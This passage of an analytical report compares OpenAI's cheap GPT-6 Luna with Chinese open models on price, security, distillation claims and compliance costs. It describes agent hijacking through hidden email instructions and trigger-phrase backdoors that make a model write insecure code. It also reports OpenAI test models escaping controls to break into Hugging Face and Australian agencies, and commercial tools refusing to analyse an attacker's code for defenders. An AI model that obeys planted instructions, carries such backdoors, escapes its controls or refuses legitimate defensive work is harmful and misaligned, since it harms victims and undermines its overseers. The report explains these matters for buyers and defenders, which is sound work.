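Chinese developers seem to have had room to cut prices. DeepSeek's business of selling model access by the token had a gross margin of 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information's figures in Nolan's article. DeepSeek spent about 17 cents to earn each dollar of that revenue, before research and other overheads. Losing money on each token is therefore an unlikely reason for its August price increase, and a shortage of chips is a likelier one.

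In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its model Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30 percent of the resulting revenue, Nolan reported, citing Reuters. A cloud company that gives up 30 percent has to charge $1.43 for every dollar it wants to keep. Agreements like this would make it easier for OpenAI to price Luna below the largest Chinese models on American clouds. Kimi K3 costs more per token than most of its Chinese rivals, yet Kimi accounts for 61 percent of open-model spending, which suggests that many businesses choose open models for reasons other than the lowest price.

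Among the closed developers, Anthropic was under the least pressure to match Luna. Its cheapest current model in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost five times as much for input as Luna did after the cut. Even so, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on model access rose from 40 to 55 percent over the year. But its customers were also watching prices. Claude Fable 5, then its most advanced model, accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that businesses wouldn't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough.

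Speakers at a conference in San Francisco credited open-source models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic with keeping business costs under control, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Axios had reported in July that both companies were also adjusting rate limits and other usage rules because reasoning models used many more tokens on long agent tasks. Usage limits can raise the effective cost of a subscription even if its price stays the same.

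Google had more reason to respond. Its Flash-Lite models compete with Luna for high-volume routine work, and Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21 to 9 percent. Google's recent recovery seems to come more from a new model, Neon, than from low prices. Forlini reported that Neon, released in late November, was well received and gaining share on OpenRouter.

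Businesses still spend far less on American open-weight models than on Chinese ones. Meta's Llama had 7 percent of open-model spending in Menlo Ventures' survey, the largest share of any Western model. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab both released new open models during 2026, but Nolan found that these generally lacked Kimi K3's scale and appeal to developers. Amazon introduced Ergo, its first open model, in early December. If Ergo proves capable and cheap, AWS could offer customers an American open model without paying Z.ai or Moonshot a share of the revenue.

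The price gap between the two product lines Friar compared has grown since September. As of December, Z.ai's new GLM-5.4 costs 14 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for input and nearly 9 times as much for output, up from 7 times and nearly 4 times for the models Friar compared. Despite the wider gap, OpenAI's revenue has levelled off.

### Charging for results

OpenAI is also trying to move some customers from per-token pricing to the outcome-based pricing that Friar mentioned at the conference. More companies were demanding a return on their AI spending. According to Estrada (2026) in *4 questions that reveal if your AI spend is paying off*, Friar had urged finance chiefs two months earlier to ask whether the value of AI's work was growing faster than its cost. Pricing by completed task makes that question easier to answer because the customer knows in advance what each success will cost.

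Suppose an AI resolves 7,000 of a company's 10,000 customer-support requests. Under ordinary pricing, the company pays for the tokens used in every attempt. At 4 cents per attempt, roughly what Luna cost per task on the Intelligence Index when Friar spoke, the total is $400. If OpenAI instead charged a hypothetical 50 cents per resolved request, the company would pay $3,500.

The second arrangement costs almost nine times as much, but the company might still accept it because it would probably compare the 50 cents with the cost of having an employee handle the same request, which could be several dollars. OpenAI would no longer have to compete on token prices that any host of an open model can undercut. It could also route easy requests to Luna and hard ones to Sol, and keep the savings.

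The protection against failed attempts is worth little for cheap models like Luna, since the 3,000 failures in the example cost only $120 in tokens. The customer must still pay employees to deal with those requests, unless the contract covers that expense. The protection is more valuable for long tasks on expensive models, where one failed attempt can cost several dollars.

The buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as a success, and a seller paid only for successes benefits from a lenient standard. A support system might record a request as resolved because the customer gave up. Contract review is even harder to measure because someone has to read the result to judge it. Outcome pricing is therefore likely to work best where software can record the result reliably, such as a completed booking or a refund that the customer doesn't dispute. Such work is often routine enough for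 a cheap model, so a buyer that can measure success itself could save money by running Luna or GLM-5.3-Flash at token prices.

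## Security and legal objections to Chinese models

Five weeks after comparing Luna with GLM-5.3 on price, Friar raised security as a second reason for businesses to avoid Chinese models. At the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, she told Bloomberg TV that businesses "want to be on more Western models on the cyber front" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*). She also wanted companies adopting Chinese models to consider "safety and security elements" (Global Times, 2026, *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models*).

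"On the cyber front" could mean that Western models are better at security work, such as finding flaws in code. It could also mean that a Chinese model is a security risk whatever it is used for, which is how Constantin reported it. The evidence for the two claims differs.

OpenAI would benefit from either. At the same summit, Friar named cybersecurity as a possible source of growth. A month earlier, OpenAI had invited 300 security leaders to its headquarters, ahead of an expected announcement about wider access to its tools for critical infrastructure (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*). Anthropic, which also sells closed models, argued in Dublin that open models carry more risk by definition.

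Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published a reply the next day. An expert told the paper that a developer's location is a poor guide to security, and that deployment, data isolation and access permissions matter more. Xiang Ligang, the only expert it named, leads a Beijing technology industry alliance. He said commercial competition was "undoubtedly" a factor in Friar's remarks. The newspaper and the alliance have their own interest in Chinese models selling well abroad.

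### Who receives the data

The expert's point about deployment is clearly right where data is concerned. Different organisations can access a company's text depending on where GLM-5.3 runs, even though the weights are the same.

| How a company uses GLM-5.3 | Who receives its text | Who secures the service |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own service | Z.ai | Mainly Z.ai |
| An American platform such as Bedrock | The platform | The platform and the customer |
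| The company's own machines | No outside company | The company |

Customers of Z.ai's own service may send it contracts, customer records or source code. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a promise of confidentiality from Z.ai may not be enough for a Western firm. Agents increase the exposure, because one request from a coding agent can contain much of a small program.

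Weights are a file of numbers and can't contact Z.ai on their own. When a customer uses GLM-5.3 on Bedrock, Amazon's machines process the text, and Z.ai can collect its share of the revenue without seeing the text. On marketplaces such as OpenRouter, by contrast, the customer may have to exclude Chinese hosts.

Running a Chinese model on an American platform doesn't change how the model behaves. A developer can train a model to work normally until it meets a particular phrase and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Nobody can rule this out by reading the weights, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger phrase. Luna's customers can't rule it out either, since they can't inspect its weights at all, but they can hold OpenAI, an American company, to its contract.

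Political bias can also remain when a Chinese model runs on another company's cloud. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers may train their models accordingly. Such bias would matter for a news summary about Taiwan but hardly at all for sorting invoices. A buyer can check for it fairly easily by asking several models the same sensitive questions.

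### What government testers found

The most detailed public security test of a GLM model is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the results apply to companies that use the model outside Z.ai's service. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 could have made the model's behaviour better or worse.

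One CAISI test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward a password. CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and tested attacks with four different goals. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks and tried it on new cases. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2.

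CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks to find ones that worked on each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This partly supports Friar's preference, although the test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack.

Access permissions limit the damage from a successful attack. A hijacked agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a password by email. So a company could reasonably use GLM-5.2 as an agent with narrow permissions but not let it control a payment system. The same precaution makes sense for Luna, which CAISI didn't include in this assessment.

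### Refusals and misuse

GLM-5.2 did worse on safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

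The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two sets of results are compatible because GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when a request sounds malicious and to comply when similar work looks like an ordinary technical task.

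Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals with further training or editing. That is a serious public risk because criminals can do it. It is a weaker reason for a particular business to avoid GLM-5.2. A company that summarizes contracts isn't much endangered by using a model that doesn't refuse to write exploits, and criminals can download the model whether or not that company uses it.

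Refusals can even hinder cyber defence. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and contained the breach, Constantin reported.

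Fortune (2026) asked Brockman whether it was concerning that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model. He didn't answer directly, but said defenders should have access to as many AI tools as possible. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the businesses that run the latest Chinese models, said that week that the models "should be used".

OpenAI also apologised in September after its models reached four Australian government agencies. One test model broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login credentials. These incidents involved models in testing or training, so they are weak evidence about the risk of buying Luna, but they make it harder to treat Western origin as a sign of safety.

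### Which models are better at security work

On capability, CAISI's results favoured the American models. The table gives its scores in percent for two hacking tests and two programming tests.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
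| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 89.6 | 80.1 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. CTF Archive is a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the ordinary versions that customers use might refuse requests that the tested versions answered.

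GLM-5.2's disadvantage may not have lasted. In a separate test, CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench. Z.ai then reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, which led it to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai's scores don't seem greatly inflated, since it reported 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, only three points above CAISI's figure. If GLM-5.3's score is also roughly right, a business choosing a model for security work in October had less reason to rule out Chinese models than CAISI's July results suggest.

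GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The two tests measure different skills, but developers can't train on a test they haven't seen. A buyer who relies on public scores may therefore overestimate how often GLM-5.2 will complete a job, and so underestimate its cost per completed job.

### The distillation accusation

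On 8 September, the day Friar made her price comparison, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Z.ai and five other Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun) of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

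The agencies say the companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also say Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

American companies had made similar accusations before. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. Anthropic didn't name Z.ai. The White House made its own accusation in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation can also strip out a model's guardrails (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns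 to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

China rejected the September accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" and urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she hadn't read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for restrictions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

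The ministry defends distillation, which the agencies also describe as legitimate and useful. Its defence doesn't address their main objections, which are to the scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of American companies' terms of use.

Some details of the accusation are odd, however. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. They also accuse Moonshot of copying gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the document's details, though they don't refute the charge.

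### Why distillation doesn't make tokens cheaper to serve

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. This saves the developer much of the cost of hiring experts to write examples and running experiments to find out which training methods work.

The answers can cost far less than OpenAI spent on the research behind them. At GPT-5.6 Sol's September price of about $20 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost about $20,000, and ten billion about $200,000.

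The source of a model's training data doesn't affect the cost of running it. A host needs the same chips, memory and electricity for GLM-5.3 whether Z.ai trained it on GPT-5.5's answers or on examples its own staff wrote.

Distillation can still reduce running costs indirectly by making a small model good enough to replace a large one, so that each task needs less computation. Developers often distil their own large models to do this. A company that has spent less on research can also accept a lower margin on its own service. Neither effect helps GLM-5.3 much in Friar's comparison, because it is a large model and its hosts charge several times as much as OpenAI does for Luna.

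The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. This complaint, too, concerns development. Even if the agencies are right, DeepSeek's price per token and the cost of its chips stay the same.

### Rules and licences

American businesses could legally buy Chinese models in the autumn of 2026. AWS added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock on 6 October, four weeks after the agencies' accusation, which it is unlikely to have done under a general ban. In November the Trump administration was still considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Senate Democrats had complained in August that unclear federal policy was driving companies towards cheap Chinese AI (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems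 decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

Narrower restrictions came earlier. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to the company. The listing doesn't stop them from downloading its published weights. Australia and Texas barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025, and other governments imposed similar bans. These bans apply to public employees and sometimes contractors, so a company that sells to governments has to check its contracts as well as the general law.

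The developers' licences mostly restrict companies that sell access to a model, so an ordinary business can use GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's models with few conditions. MiniMax M3 is the exception, since its licence requires written permission for any commercial use.

The agencies' accusation could also affect customers of American models, because the agencies advised American AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. A legitimate business that moves a large workload to Luna in one day might look suspicious and get worse answers without knowing why.

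American models also carry political risk. According to Fortune, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.3's weights can't lose access that suddenly, although a new law could still ban it from using them.

### What compliance does to the price

Security review is mostly a fixed cost, so it matters less the more a buyer uses the model. Suppose approving a Chinese model costs a company $20,000 in legal and engineering time, an invented figure. The next table shows how many of the earlier billion-token jobs it would take to recover that sum if each model used the same number of tokens. Prices are from September, except GPT-6 Luna's.

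| Change of model | Saving per job | Jobs needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GLM-5.3 | $4,160 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GLM-5.3-Flash | $120 | 167 |
| GPT-6 Luna to GLM-5.3-Flash | none, costs $50 more | never |

A business running one such job a month would need almost 14 years to recover the cost of moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to GLM-5.3-Flash, while a company with AT&T's traffic of 45 billion tokens a day would need about four days. For a small buyer that already has an OpenAI contract, the review alone can make Luna cheaper, even though Flash has the lower list price.

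Running the weights privately adds recurring work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing among the company's tasks. Luna requires some of this work too, so the comparison should count only the extra. If the extra work on GLM-5.3-Flash cost $2,000 a month, a company saving $120 per job over GPT-5.6 Luna would have to run 17 jobs a month to recover it, before counting any difference in hardware costs.

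A ban's effect on price depends on what it covers. A ban covering only services run by Chinese companies would hardly change the comparison with Luna, because buyers could still get GLM-5.3-Flash from Doubleword at Z.ai's price or from Azure at a 25 percent markup.

Even if a ban covers Chinese models wherever they run, Luna still has to compete with American open-weight models. At Bedrock's August prices, the job cost $180 with Google's Gemma 4 31B, $215 with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and $352 with Luna.

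Such a ban would cost a company more if it uses GLM-5.3 for difficult work. In the earlier routing example, sending routine requests to GPT-5.6 Luna and the difficult 10% to GLM-5.3 cost $472. Replacing GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol would raise the bill to $888, all of it paid to OpenAI.
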